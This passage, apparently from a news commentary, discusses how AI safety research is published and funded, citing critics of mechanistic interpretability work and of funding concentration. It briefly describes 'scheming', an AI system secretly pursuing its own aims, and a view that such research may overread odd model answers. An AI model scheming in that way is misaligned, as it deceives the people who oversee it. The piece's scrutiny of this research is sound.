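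The system has advantages. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing group Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest academic conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which is a very long time when companies release models so often. Peer review in computer science is also poor, and some overworked reviewers hand the job to ChatGPT.

But Transformer found signs that the field was missing useful criticism. Many newcomers study "mechanistic interpretability", the attempt to understand a model by examining its internal workings. Academics who study language complained that these newcomers often rediscover existing methods because they don't read or publish in the usual places. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, called the enthusiasm for this work misguided and blamed the preferences of Anthropic's leaders and related funders. If he is right, a few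 people's judgement has misdirected much of a small field.

Another group of researchers compared work on "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues its own aims, with studies of ape language in the 1970s. The earlier scientists were so eager to find language in apes that they saw more of it than was there. People who fear rogue AI may similarly read too much into a strange answer from a model. The group took scheming seriously and wanted better evidence for it.

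Critics with different training and funders might correct people who are wrong about hidden dangers, even though events can't. When the computer scientist David Krueger asked safety researchers outside universities why they avoided ordinary academic publications, one common reply was "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me."

Shared funding makes this harder to fix. Coefficient Giving had put more than $205 million into work on advanced AI since January 2024, and it is also the main funder of Transformer, as the article discloses. Transformer still published the criticism, so funding does not always prevent dissent. However, a critic who depends on the same donor as the people they criticise will struggle to convince anyone who already suspects the whole network. A more convincing test would be to pay sceptical academics, chosen by a different funder, to try to disprove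 the field's main results.
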